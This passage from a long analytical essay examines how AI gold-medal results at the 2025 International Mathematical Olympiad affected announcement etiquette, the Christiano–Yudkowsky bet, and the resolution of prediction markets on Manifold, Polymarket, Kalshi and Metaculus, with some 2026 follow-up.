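| At least a week after the ceremony | Coordinators in general, according to Myers | Unclear | 26 July |
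| Until 28 July | IMO representatives, according to Samin | Companies cooperating with the IMO | 28 July |

The request to wait until the ceremony ended has the least support, because only Brown described it. In an early reply, he said he had told "one organizer" about the coming post, and that this person asked OpenAI to wait until then. In a later post that Willison copied, Brown called the person an IMO board member and said nobody had asked for a longer delay. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a board member can also be an organizer. But Brown didn't name the person, and no board member has publicly confirmed the conversation.

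Myers described the one-week wait as the general view among coordinators. He didn't say that anyone had told OpenAI about it. Samin made the stronger claim that the IMO had asked AI companies to wait a week, but he attributed it to a friend.

The request to wait until 28 July has the best support. Samin wrote that the companies agreed to this date in person on 16 July. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* also referred to an agreed date and, before Harmonic made its announcement, reported that the company still planned to wait until then. The one-week wait and the 28 July date may have been the same request, since a week after the ceremony was a Saturday and 28 July was the following Monday.

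Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave another account of the request. He said the IMO Board had originally asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had received the acclaim they deserved. His account didn't include a date. "All AI labs" would include OpenAI, but he didn't say how the Board had told companies that weren't taking part.

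Google DeepMind also announced before 28 July, about 57 hours after OpenAI. This was also too soon by the coordinators' standard of a week. Hassabis said the company had received permission, which is believable because Google's announcement included a statement from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* reported that Google had moved its date forward because of OpenAI.

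### Was OpenAI bound by any of them?

OpenAI does not seem to have broken an agreement. By every account, it was outside the group of companies that cooperated with the IMO, so it had not agreed to wait until 28 July. Samin claimed that organizers had directly asked OpenAI not to announce straight after the contest, but Brown denied this. Myers, who had much better access to the organizers than Samin had, made no such claim.

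Brown's account has a small inconsistency. He first wrote that, apart from the conversation with the organizer, "We weren't in touch with IMO". Two days later he mentioned that the IMO had emailed OpenAI an invitation to the Lean version of the contest, and that OpenAI had declined. He probably meant at first that OpenAI had no arrangement with the IMO about its natural-language attempt. But from the invitation, OpenAI knew that the IMO was organizing something for AI companies and whom to ask about it.

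The better criticism of OpenAI is that it could have asked the organizers what the other companies were doing. Someone involved in the official arrangement told Samin that OpenAI had effectively chosen not to cooperate, and therefore not to know what ground rules the other companies had agreed to. Brown did ask, or at least tell, someone, but apparently only shortly before the post.

If Brown's account is accurate, the board member's request is puzzling, because three days earlier IMO representatives had agreed with other companies on an announcement date more than a week after the ceremony. The board member may not have known about that agreement, may have thought it applied only to those companies, or may have asked only for what OpenAI would clearly accept.

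### "Rude and inappropriate"

Myers's message on the Lean server became the main evidence that the IMO community disapproved. He had spoken to Ria van Huffel, the IMO's Secretary General, at the closing party. He wrote that she was happy for him to report that the Jury and coordinators generally thought it "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce results so close to the contest.

He said he couldn't speak for the IMO or its Board, hadn't been able to discuss the matter with Dolinar, and doubted that the Board could meet while its members were travelling home. He also thought that none of the 91 coordinators had graded OpenAI's proofs. His message is good evidence of what many people at the contest felt, but it was not an official ruling.

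A Mashable story that Creative Collaboration reposted called Myers's complaint hearsay because he had not confirmed that a screenshot of the message was genuine. His original message is in the Lean server's public archive.

According to the volunteer grader, the early announcement led reporters to write about AI models when they might have written about the students, and it made other companies hurry to publish. The volunteer also attributed the laptop episode at the closing celebrations to the announcement, though OpenAI can't be responsible for everything its competitors did.

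Myers was angry about more than the post itself, which he saw as part of a habit among AI companies of taking what they want without considering anyone else. He gave another example from the contest, where programs that collect web pages for AI companies had apparently overloaded the system coordinators used to enter scores, and the organizers had to take down the public live scoreboard.

In OpenAI's defence, the older custom may have been less strict than the coordinators' one-week standard. In another Lean thread, *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025), Oliver Nash, who used to work at Google DeepMind, wrote that the 2024 team had promised to share nothing until the competition had finished. OpenAI roughly met that standard, depending on whether the closing party counts as part of the competition. It's also debatable how much attention the students lost overall, since the AI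 results led many more people to read about the contest, though they may have read mostly about AI.

In a public closing-day statement, the IMO's organizers had also said that companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models on this year's problems" and that the results would be of great interest. The statement included Dolinar's warning about methods the IMO could not validate, which the host organisation later cited when The Sizzle asked about OpenAI. But the statement mentions an event "later this morning", so it apparently predates OpenAI's evening post. If so, Dolinar was warning about the results of companies that *had* cooperated with the IMO.

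Some Lean users tried to hold their own waiting period. In *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), Kevin Buzzard called it distasteful that OpenAI had been so quick to announce when everyone else was waiting. Jason Rute and Justin Asher then proposed pausing discussion of OpenAI's model for a week or so, out of respect for the students. About sixteen and a half hours later, someone posted the news from Google DeepMind.

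### What the date meant for the bets

No known resolution criterion penalized a company for announcing early, so a trader who thought OpenAI had behaved badly had no grounds for a "no" resolution. Christiano's conditions covered when the AI existed, how it made its attempt and whether there was a credible public announcement.

The announcement date could have mattered to a question with a short reporting deadline. Suppose a question asked whether a company would announce a gold score by 25 July 2025. It would have resolved yes on OpenAI's post if self-grading counted, and on Google's if it didn't. If both companies had waited until 28 July, it would have resolved no, even though their AI systems were just as capable. The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky ran to the end of 2025 by the looser reading, so a nine-day delay would not have affected it.

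Christiano had also said he would be more suspicious if a company made its *attempt* more than a week after the contest. This condition concerns the date of the attempt, which could be confused with the date of the announcement. A company might finish its attempt on 17 July and wait until 28 July to announce it out of respect for the IMO's wishes, which would be a good reason for the delay. Outsiders would then need evidence of when the company finished.

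Companies that cooperated with the IMO could get that evidence from the 18 July submission deadline, because an official score meant that the proofs had existed within two days of the second exam. OpenAI had no such record, but Wei published its proofs on 19 July, so they existed within three days of the exam. If OpenAI had kept its self-graded result private until 28 July, outsiders would have had to take its word that the model hadn't seen solutions posted online by then. In this one respect, the early announcement made OpenAI's result better evidence for the bet.

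An early post rules out a long period of tinkering, but three days is still long enough to adjust a system after seeing the problems, as AlphaProof's training during the 2024 contest showed.

### Trading on an unverified post

Prediction markets had given an AI only about an 18% chance of winning IMO gold by 2025, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. Traders then had to decide how much to trust Wei's post. For most of that weekend, only OpenAI's employees and the graders they had chosen had vouched for the score.

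A large price rise was reasonable even before anyone confirmed the score, because one success by any company was enough. For example, a trader might have thought there was an 80% chance that OpenAI's result would hold up, and separately a 70% chance that Google DeepMind also had a gold. If these were independent, the chance of at least one valid gold was

1 − (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.94.

A public hint that Google DeepMind also had gold appeared more than nine hours before OpenAI's announcement. In the chat screenshot posted on X on the morning of 19 July, one person asked whether DeepMind had gold too, and another answered yes. This was a rumour from unnamed people, but anyone who believed it could have bought "yes" shares before the price reflected OpenAI's result.

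Waiting periods are bad for markets because they extend the time in which only a few people know the answer. If all the companies had kept quiet until 28 July, their employees and the IMO's graders could have known about a gold for more than a week while traders still thought it unlikely. Manifold uses play money, which limits the harm, but real-money markets would have the same problem. Still, organizers of a school contest have little reason to put traders ahead of students.

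OpenAI's post probably also shortened the wait for official confirmation. If it led Google to announce early, traders whose questions required an officially graded gold got their answer about six days sooner than planned.

Few experts were available to assess an early announcement. Myers had warned in Jiang's thread in June that hurried companies might announce while many of the people who could comment were busy at the IMO or on their way home. Buzzard said in the same discussion that he was nervous about chaos in July, partly because large bets might depend on his opinion about whether an AI had met the IMO Grand Challenge.

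### The 2026 announcements

The companies announced their results quickly again in 2026. Students sat the exams on 15 and 16 July, according to Australian Maths Trust's *Australia's brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026), and 任 dated the closing ceremony to 20 July. 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026) had reported Huawei's perfect score by 10:33 pm in China on 21 July. AFP reported that Huawei announced the result on Wednesday 22 July, which began about an hour and a half later.

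It's not clear that the companies had to wait before announcing their results. If the coordinators' one-week standard from 2025 had applied, Huawei should have waited until 27 July. AFP's story, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* (GMA Network, 2026), described when companies received the problems and how they submitted answers, but not when they could publish. Neither the IMO nor the companies seem to have published an announcement date, so outsiders can't tell whether Huawei and Xiaohongshu kept to one.

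Huawei at least seems to have had the IMO's goodwill. 中华网 reported that the IMO had specially invited the company, and quoted Dolinar congratulating it on "a perfect score of 42 points". That makes a breach less likely, though he could have sent the congratulations before he knew when Huawei would publish them. The congratulations also support Huawei's score better than the company's word alone.

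Anyone trading on the best AI score of 2026 who expected no announcements until a week after the ceremony would have been wrong by about six days.

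## How were the 2021 bet and the market built on it settled?

Under the conditions Christiano had posted by early June 2025, the July results were good enough for Yudkowsky to win the bet. But neither man is known to have publicly declared it over. That mattered to about 2,900 traders on Manifold, because their market depended on one of the two men saying that an AI had succeeded.

### Either man could settle the market

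Austin Chen, who co-founded the site, opened the market in February 2022, just after Christiano wrote up the two forecasts. By 12 July 2025 people had traded about 5 million mana on it. The market's description is mostly a long quotation from Christiano's post, plus a one-sentence rule that the market resolves yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges that an AI has done it.

Under this rule, Chen didn't have to define an AI gold medal. If people argued about running times or a missing point, he could wait for the two men who knew what they had meant. But traders had to forecast both whether an AI would get gold and whether one of these men would then say so.

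The description didn't cover what would happen if both bettors stayed silent. After Google DeepMind's 2024 silver, a trader on Manifold raised a hypothetical case with Chen in which a model gets gold and almost certainly hadn't seen the questions, but nobody knows how long it ran, how many attempts it made or exactly what procedure it used. In this case, most people accept the gold, but neither bettor comments.

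The reply, apparently from Chen, was that this would be very surprising if the AI had kept to the time limit. The trader then asked what would happen if Yudkowsky thought the result looked good but couldn't tell whether the AI had finished in time. The answer was that this would also be surprising, since a company whose system met the limit would presumably mention it, but that if it did happen, it might be best to wait for more information before resolving.

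Chen said the market would still resolve yes if one man confirmed the result and the other rejected it, though he would first wait for them to confer.

This made yes more likely in any borderline case. Suppose each man has a 40% chance of accepting a doubtful result, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one accepts it is

1 − 0.6² = 0.64,

while the chance that both accept it is only 0.4² = 0.16. In practice they would talk to each other, which would bring the chance closer to 40%. The two acknowledgements would also mean different things. Christiano would be conceding, while Yudkowsky would be declaring himself the winner, and Chen's rule counted them equally. Still, the two had staked only their reputations, so a dubious claim of victory could have cost Yudkowsky the thing he was trying to win.

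### What worried the traders

A trader called pietrokc kept coming back to the market and deciding not to bet. In a comment on Manifold in spring 2025, pietrokc complained that the outcome would depend on whether "two random people" thought the test was fair, and that the rule was biased towards yes because only one of them had to think so. pietrokc was imagining a company announcing gold in December 2025 with a model that had probably trained on the solutions.

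Another trader, Lorenzo, objected that Yudkowsky and Christiano were hardly random people. Lorenzo was more worried that the IMO's organisers might choose problems that AI systems are bad at, or that the leading companies might not put much effort into the contest. When asked what such a problem would look like, Lorenzo suggested a contrived two-player game. Problem 5 of the 2025 exam was a two-player game, and several AI systems solved it.

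Other traders worried that Yudkowsky or Christiano would make an ambiguous statement about the outcome. One on Manifold imagined one of the two men saying he had been right in spirit while admitting that he had lost by the letter of the bet. Someone else asked Chen what he would do if, in December, one of them said that the top companies probably had gold-level systems but that the systems they had shown might have trained on the problems. Chen doesn't seem to have answered. Yudkowsky told traders on Manifold that he hoped he and Christiano would write up the outcome "in enough detail for this market to use".

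A few smaller markets also depended on Chen's. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) planned to copy Chen's resolution if some outsiders could use the AI that settled Chen's market. The creator resolved their own market no on 29 July 2025, citing MathArena's tests of public models.

### From 40% to 93%

The table gives the market's price at several points, taken from its pages and from people who mentioned it at the time.

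| When | Price of "yes" | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 58%, then 40% | One trader bets against the new market |
| Late summer and autumn 2024 | About 70% | Google DeepMind has silver; OpenAI presents o1 |
| February 2025 | 81–91% | OpenAI releases o3-mini |
| Spring 2025 | 82% | Traders wait for the contest |
| 12 July 2025 | 45% | The first exam is three days away |
| Just before OpenAI's post | About 40% | The students have finished |
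| After OpenAI's post | 93% | Nobody outside OpenAI's process has confirmed the score |

Even at 40% in 2022, the market was far above the two men's forecasts of 8% and 16%. The trader who pushed the price down thought the bet was a bargain, but expected it to tie up their mana for years. Long markets often have this problem, because people who think a price is wrong can earn more by trading on something that will settle next month.

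In July 2024, the page showed a 20-point rise beside a comment about a retracted article that had reported that Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver, and a 30-point rise beside the official announcement. The two rises may overlap. Chen also changed the title that day from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025".

Traders had reason to be cautious after the silver, since the systems had needed days. One trader asked whether timing wasn't why the price was no higher, on the page where buyers and sellers were offering 10,000 mana each at around 70%. Others pointed out that the 2025 problems might be unsuitable, or that Google DeepMind might not pay to run its system again.

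By early 2025 opinion had shifted, and small "yes" orders went through on Manifold at 91%. One buyer asked why news of more efficient training methods hadn't pushed the price higher, and another trader replied that the news was probably already priced in. Those still betting "no" said that AI couldn't do combinatorics, and that AlphaProof had arguably been lucky with the type of problem it got as Problem 6 in 2024. They could also point to a test that spring, linked on Manifold, in which leading language models scored under 5% on the US national olympiad.

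The fall to 45% by July is harder to explain. A commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* said the price had dropped as the year went on, as if time were running out. But Christiano had told traders in early 2025 that he would judge only by that year's contest. On that reading, the passage of time between February and July didn't reduce the chance, because the only exam that counted hadn't happened yet.

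Traders may have lost confidence because no company had shown a system that looked clearly good enough. Christiano's detailed conditions could also have lowered the price, since they made him less likely to accept a slow or late result. Sempere mentioned those conditions in a 4 June newsletter, so traders had over a month to react. Both explanations could be true, and the prices alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

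One news story about OpenAI's announcement reported that prediction markets had put the probability at only 18% beforehand. That figure doesn't match this market and probably came from a question with stricter terms.

When OpenAI posted its result, a commenter under Christiano's 2022 post noted the jump to 93%. The commenter didn't think the result counted under the bet yet, but thought it was close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another commenter thought it already met Yudkowsky's looser wording.

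Traders may have seen less than a 7% chance of failure even though the price was 93%. Sempere's newsletter had just described a Manifold user who noticed how hard it is to get prices close to 100%, even for a sure thing. Someone who buys at 93% earns at most about 7.5%, and has to wait for the market to resolve to collect it. In this case they also had to wait for one of two busy people to comment.

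### "Built before the IMO"

Christiano's conditions on time, translation and grading each led to a separate dispute. His remaining conditions were meant to ensure that the AI took the exam with software, computers and settings that the company had fixed before 15 July 2025.

Under Christiano's standard, the program and settings must be chosen in advance. Suppose a company finishes two models in June, runs both on the exam, and gets 28 points from one and 35 from the other. If it reports the 35, the result doesn't count, because the company chose between the models after seeing their scores, even though both existed before the contest.

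The ban on adjusting the system after seeing the problems also covers hints. A team would have broken the ban if it noticed its model kept missing an induction argument in Problem 1 and added a hint to the instructions, even if the model then wrote the whole proof.

Christiano followed the IMO Grand Challenge in allowing no partial credit, so the AI had to reach the gold threshold with complete solutions alone. In 2025 the threshold was 35 points, which required five complete solutions. Epoch AI described the five problems that each company's model solved as "just enough for a gold medal". An AI with four complete solutions and seven points in partial credit on the other two problems would have reached 35 without meeting Christiano's condition.

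On Manifold, he had an unusual fallback for proofs that were hard to grade. He didn't want to quibble over whether a proof deserved 6 points or 7. If a company had no defensible claim to gold but the grading was genuinely uncertain, he would settle the bet at his own probability that the proofs would have earned full marks on enough problems, assuming a capable team leader argued for the AI. If a proof was too long for any student to have written, and nobody could guess how the Jury would treat it, he would lean towards no.

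A bet in bits can be settled with such an answer. At a 70% probability, Yudkowsky would get about 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.13 ≈ 0.66 bits. Chen's market had no rule for a 70% acknowledgement.

### How the two results measure up

The table checks both results against Christiano's conditions. "By its account" means that only the company has vouched for it.

| Condition | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
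| Credible public announcement | Met | Met |
| Enough complete solutions, no partial credit | Met, with five | Met, with five |
| Defensible grading | Met, by its own panel and published proofs | Met, by IMO coordinators |
| One final proof per problem | Met, by its account | Apparently met |
| At most 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Met, by its account | Met, by its account |
| Fair translation into a formal language | Not applicable | Not applicable |
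| Software and computers ready before 15 July | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Program and settings chosen before 15 July | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| No adjustment after seeing the problems | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| No picking the best of several full-length attempts | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Attempt within a week of the contest | Met | Met |

Neither company is known to have broken any of the conditions. The undisclosed ones mostly concern what happened inside each company between the morning of 15 July and when it had its final proofs.

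Nobody builds a large computing cluster in three days, so the hardware condition was very likely met. It is less certain that OpenAI met the software condition, because its software was so new. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei said he had once thought a gold in 2025 really unlikely and that the specific effort began only a couple of months before the contest. A team working that close to the deadline could easily still have been choosing settings in the final week, which would have been allowed on 14 July but not on 16 July. OpenAI hasn't said when it made its final choice.

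It is unclear when Google DeepMind prepared the solutions and general tips it gave Gemini, because its announcement, as quoted by Willison, doesn't give a date. Christiano's conditions allow this kind of preparation if the company did it before the exam. Tips written after someone had read the problems would count as an adjustment.

Christiano had expected that outsiders wouldn't know these things, and had promised the benefit of the doubt to companies that made their attempts within a week of the contest. Both companies qualify because they had their proofs within three days of the second exam.

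The number of attempts is the weakest point. A contestant gets one try, but Wei didn't mention this when he said that OpenAI had followed the contestants' rules. Christiano had planned to ask companies when something was unclear, and this would have been a good question for both companies. But without any sign of repeated attempts, it would be odd to reject two separate golds when one was enough.

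The long argument over dates also turned out not to matter much. Both companies finished within days of the exam, so traders never had to decide how to treat a model from November. A company that changed a setting on 16 July would have failed Christiano's wording, but the capability would still have existed by the end of 2025, as Yudkowsky's wording required. Yudkowsky could then have settled Chen's market by himself by acknowledging the result.

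### After the result

It seems that Christiano hasn't conceded, Yudkowsky hasn't claimed victory, and the two haven't published the joint write-up that Yudkowsky had told traders to expect.

The nearest thing to a verdict from Christiano came before the contest, in the same comment as his conditions. He wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. In other words, AI had already done better than he would have guessed in about nine cases out of ten. He also thought he had made a classic mistake in 2021 by overestimating how hard the tasks in his own field were. (Christiano had competed at the IMO in 2008.)

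Christiano also attributed his low early numbers to Yudkowsky having picked the subject. If someone goes through all your forecasts and bets against the one they think is most wrong, that forecast is more likely than the others to be bad. This is a fair point about how much the bet can reveal about Christiano's judgment in general, but it doesn't change who won.

If both men accept the result, Yudkowsky gets 1 bit. In 2022, a commenter converted the bet into play money. Each man starts with 1,000 mana, and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. After a gold, Yudkowsky has 1,333 and Christiano 667, so Yudkowsky has twice as much. Without a gold, Christiano would have had 1,037 and Yudkowsky 963, a ratio of about 1.08.

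Christiano had also decided in 2022 that if an AI got gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would change his views on AI in the direction he had described, but by less. The actual win fit that description. Under his rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was Problem 6, because it was combinatorics, and neither gold-scoring model solved it. His 4% forecast on the hardest problem therefore came out well, but it didn't put him ahead of Yudkowsky, who had never given a number for it.

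The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the outcome was "not super clear cut", because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem. Epoch AI's reading of the exam supports this view, since it argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. But when Christiano gave his 8% estimate, he already knew that a gold could depend on a convenient set of problems, and the two men had made their bet about gold.

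Chen's market probably resolved yes, though the evidence is indirect. In a discussion of OpenAI's result, a trader who had bought "yes" at about 20% reported a profit of 106 mana and a rank of 537th among the market's "top traders", a list Manifold shows on resolved markets. The profit alone would be weak evidence, because the trader's shares were already worth several times their cost at a price of 93%.

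If it did resolve yes, then either one of the bettors had acknowledged the result somewhere, perhaps privately to Chen, or Chen had gone ahead without them. The date isn't known either. (The site had voided a separate version of the market for cash prizes well before the contest, so that says nothing about how this one ended.)

### The $500 bet with Michael Vassar

Another bet on the same event was for real money. In 2023 a forum user bet $500 against Michael Vassar, a former president of the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, that an AI would win IMO gold by 2026. They arranged it on Twitter, and Mowshowitz agreed to decide the outcome if they couldn't.

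The two bettors took most of their terms from a forecasting question, apparently Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). The AI had to reach a gold-medal score on the most recent IMO at the time, so older exams didn't count. The bettors dropped the requirement that the AI be open source, and the forum user hoped it would be closed. The change mattered because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both kept their 2025 models closed.

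The forum user argued that once AI could beat humans at mathematics, there would be no other fundamental kind of thinking in which people were still better. The user wanted those who disagreed to state their views before the event, so that they would notice being surprised. The user thought a loss would suggest that AI lacked good methods for searching through possible solutions, more than it lacked computing power.

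One commenter argued that winning an olympiad wouldn't mean beating humans at mathematics, since proving a major theorem takes quite different abilities. The commenter also worried that an AI would have trained on very similar problems, and gave an AI that hadn't trained on any past contest problems a 30–35% chance of gold by 2026. Others found that restriction ridiculous. Contestants practise on old problems for years, and the terms already ruled out the unfair case of an AI that had seen the exam beforehand.

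After Google DeepMind's silver in 2024, the forum user added that a win now looked very likely. On 19 July 2025 someone posted OpenAI's announcement under the bet. There is no public record of Vassar conceding or paying, or of either side asking Mowshowitz to rule.

Mowshowitz would probably have ruled for the forum user. When he wrote about the OpenAI and Google DeepMind results that week, he treated both as gold-level performances. He thought people could mostly trust OpenAI's score of 35, because someone would already have found any mistake in the published proofs that would lower it. If he had doubted OpenAI's graders, he could have relied on Google DeepMind's officially graded score.

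## Why did other questions about the same result settle differently?

Two markets on the 2025 result had almost the same wording but opposite outcomes. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* asked whether an AI would "win Gold" at each of several school olympiads by the end of 2025, and settled the mathematics part as yes after Google DeepMind's announcement. Polymarket asked whether any AI "gets a gold medal" at the IMO by the same date. People traded about $1 million on that question, and the last trades listed by Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, were at 99.9 cents for "no".

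The creator of the Manifold question could accept a company's announcement, but Polymarket had named two outside organizations as its sources, and neither is known to have declared a winner. The table compares these two questions with others on the same subject.

| Question | What had to happen | Who confirms it | Time limit for the AI | Must the AI be open? | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
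| Polymarket, 2025 | An AI "gets a gold medal" | IMO Grand Challenge and AIMO Prize | None stated | Not stated, but both sources require it | 31 December 2025 | Last trades at 99.9 cents for no |
| Kalshi | Someone wins the Grand Challenge or the AIMO grand prize | Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets | None stated | Not stated, but both sources require it | Before 1 January 2026 | No by its terms; final ruling unclear |
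| Metaculus, main question | An open-source AI wins gold | Metaculus staff | Unclear | Yes | 2100 | Still open in October 2025 |
| Metaculus, public models | A publicly available language model achieves gold | Metaculus staff | Unclear | The public must have access | 1 January 2030 | Still open in October 2025 |
| Manifold, strict 2025 rules | An AI gets a gold score on the 2025 exam | Reliable publications | 4.5 hours for each three problems | No | 20 August 2025 | Yes by its terms |
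| Manifold, several olympiads | An AI wins gold | The creator | None stated | No | End of 2025 | Yes |
| Manifold, public access | An AI that outsiders could use before the exam would get gold | The creator | None stated | Some outsiders must be able to run it | None stated | No, on 29 July 2025 |
| Manifold, published models | An AI published before the exam gets gold | Developers, reputable sources or papers | 4.5 hours a day, or an equivalent result later | Available, or described in a paper | 1 September 2025 | At 6% in August 2025 |
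| Manifold, cash version of the 2021 bet | Christiano or Yudkowsky says an AI has done it | Christiano or Yudkowsky | As in the Grand Challenge | No | End of 2025 | Void, on 9 December 2024 |
| Polymarket, 2026 | An AI "gets a gold medal" in 2026 | IMO Grand Challenge and AIMO Prize | None stated | Not stated, but both sources require it | 31 December 2026 | At 15–22% in August 2026 |

### Was "no" the right answer on Polymarket?

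The first condition in Polymarket's rules was that any AI gets a gold medal. The rules then listed the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the resolution source. Under the final clause, the market resolves yes if either source "demonstrates that an AI has won the challenge/prize".

Someone holding "yes" shares could argue that the last sentence gives one way to reach yes but doesn't rule out others. The first sentence would then set the condition, and Google DeepMind's score would meet it because the IMO's president had confirmed the score.

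This would be easy to accept if the first sentence were clearer, but no AI can literally get a medal. A yes therefore depends on two generous readings, one that treats a score as a medal and one that looks past the named sources. The case for no seems stronger, even though most people who read only the title would call that answer wrong.

By the end, traders were almost certain the answer would be "no". One paid $99.90 for 100 "no" shares on three occasions, to earn ten cents each time. Others bought "yes" shares at a tenth of a cent each as long shots, including one who got about 56 for six cents. These prices make it very likely that the market settled as "no". No formal challenge to that outcome is known.

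A challenge would have gone to a vote of UMA's token holders. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* cites a Bloomberg finding that nine wallets control more than half of the tokens used in these votes. The Iran dispute it describes resembles the olympiad one. Traders who wanted the market to resolve yes pointed to public statements describing a permanent end to military operations, while their opponents said nobody had signed a final document.

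UMA's voters don't always require official confirmation. In March 2025 they settled a $7 million question about a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States as yes, although the two countries had announced no official agreement. So a challenge over the olympiad might have succeeded. But a challenger typically has to deposit $750, and people who had spent a few cents on "yes" had little reason to risk that much.

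### Kalshi's short summary and its longer contract

Kalshi published two descriptions of the same bet, with different conditions. The summary in Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* said the market would resolve yes if an AI had won "the gold medal at the International Math Olympiad" before 1 January 2026. The formal contract, Kalshi's *IMOAI*, pays only if someone has won the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO grand prize, and its payout condition does not mention an IMO medal.

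The market page named the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets as the bodies that verify the outcome, but neither its summary nor its background text included a warning that a closed model wouldn't count. The background text discussed whether a model might have trained on similar problems and said that the AI had to take a current exam. A trader could learn that closed models were excluded only by looking up the rules of the two competitions.

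The 2025 scores were not enough for a yes under Kalshi's contract, though it's unclear whether Kalshi formally settled the market as a no. The exchange can start a review of an outcome at its sole discretion, so an unhappy trader had no equivalent of UMA's vote. Revisions made after the contract expires also don't count, so a prize announcement in 2026 couldn't turn a bet on 2025 into a yes.

The sums were smaller than on Polymarket, at about $88,000 in total trades.

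### Why the sources had nothing to announce

Two bodies devoted to AI and the olympiad declared nothing after two companies reported gold. Their job was to say whether anyone had met the conditions the bodies themselves had set.

The IMO Grand Challenge required Lean proofs from an AI that was open source before the contest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind used closed models that wrote their proofs in prose, so they failed both conditions. Harmonic and ByteDance worked in Lean, but to qualify they would still have needed to release their systems before the exam.

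The AIMO Prize didn't require the use of Lean, but the winning model had to be public. When XTX Markets launched the $10 million fund, the Oxford Mathematical Institute described the $5 million grand prize as going to the first "publicly-shared AI model" capable of IMO gold. XTX Markets says it created the fund to encourage open development. Google DeepMind had kept its model private, so awarding it the grand prize would have gone against that purpose.

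This also makes XTX Markets an unusual source for settling a bet. Unlike a newspaper reporting a gold score, it owes $5 million to anyone it declares the grand prize winner.

Most of the prize's activity was in smaller competitions leading up to the grand prize. XTX Markets opened the first of these, worth $1.048 million, on the data science site Kaggle. In *AIMO Remarks*, a talk about the top entries to the 2025 competition, Frieder (2025) argued that open models were rapidly catching up with closed ones on tasks where researchers agree on the right benchmark. That is some evidence that the grand prize was within reach, but it doesn't show that any model had won it.

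Whoever wrote the Polymarket and Kalshi questions probably chose these sources because they looked authoritative and had "IMO" or "Mathematical Olympiad" in their names. The sources would have worked well if an open model had been the first to reach gold.

Some traders noticed the problem before the contest. On Manifold's strict 2025 question, one pointed out that the real-money markets stood at about 30% while Manifold stood at 70%. Another guessed that the real-money questions were about an open-source AI.

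If both prices were right, they also say how likely this mess was. A gold that satisfied the stricter questions would nearly always satisfy the looser one as well. The chance of a gold that counted on Manifold but not for real money was then about

0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

Even if an AI did get gold, there was only a 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43% chance that it would also satisfy the named sources. This calculation is rough because different people trade on the different sites, but it suggests that the split outcome was not very unlikely given the markets' combined odds.

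### Metaculus waits for an open model

The main Metaculus question explicitly asks when an *open-source* AI will reach a gold score on the most recent IMO. It opened on 8 March 2021 and can stay open until 2100.

An older web address for the question leaves out "open-source", which suggests that Metaculus added the word to the title later. The word was already in the title by October 2024, so any such change wasn't a reaction to the companies' later results. Yudkowsky had complained about the open-source requirement in 2021, so adding it to the title would only have made an existing requirement harder to miss.

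The gold scores of July 2025 therefore left the question open, and they don't seem to have moved the forecast much. In October 2024 the median forecast for an open-source gold was July 2026. A year later, after two closed models had scored gold, Metaculus showed an estimate of 15 August 2026.

A second question dropped the open-source condition but still required public access. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) opened a week after Google DeepMind announced its silver. In March 2025 the median forecast was December 2025. By October it had moved to July 2026, which is consistent with the question's wording, since the 2025 contest had passed and the models that got gold were not yet available to the public.

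Metaculus also had a separate question about what year someone would win the AIMO grand prize. Forecasters there could therefore give different answers about an AI's ability, its availability and the prize, whereas Polymarket had combined the three in one question.

Open models have since come closer to settling the main question. In a comment on Manifold's *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score?*, an automated trader named DeepSeek-Math-V2 as a gold-level system on the 2025 problems. The trader was correcting its own earlier mistake about AlphaProof, so the comment isn't a strong source. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model as open-weight, so anyone can download it. If the question follows the Grand Challenge's rule, a model released after the exam would be too late to count.

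The 2026 contest produced a better candidate, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which reached gold under official grading. Moshkov and colleagues published the method as an open recipe. Whether the result counts could depend on what NVIDIA had released before the exam, and on whether "open-source" covers the training data and code as well as the model. It's unclear whether Metaculus has settled the question since the contest.

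### Manifold's strict question and its cash experiment

The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* instead listed the conditions. The AI had to take the 2025 exam within the students' time limits, without the internet and without having seen the problems. It could use prose or a formal language, and any amount of computing power. Reliable publications had to report the score by 20 August 2025.

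The one-month deadline was meant to give companies time to check and publish their results, while leaving little time for the solutions to get into a new model's training data. Christiano's conditions dealt with the same risk by depending on when the company made its attempt. That test is more precise, but harder for an outsider to verify.

OpenAI's result appears to meet these rules, going by the announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, so the market should have settled as yes. The result also fits the creator's loose description of gold as "top ~50 human performance". The AI's score of 35 would have tied for 28th place, since only 27 students scored higher in 2025.

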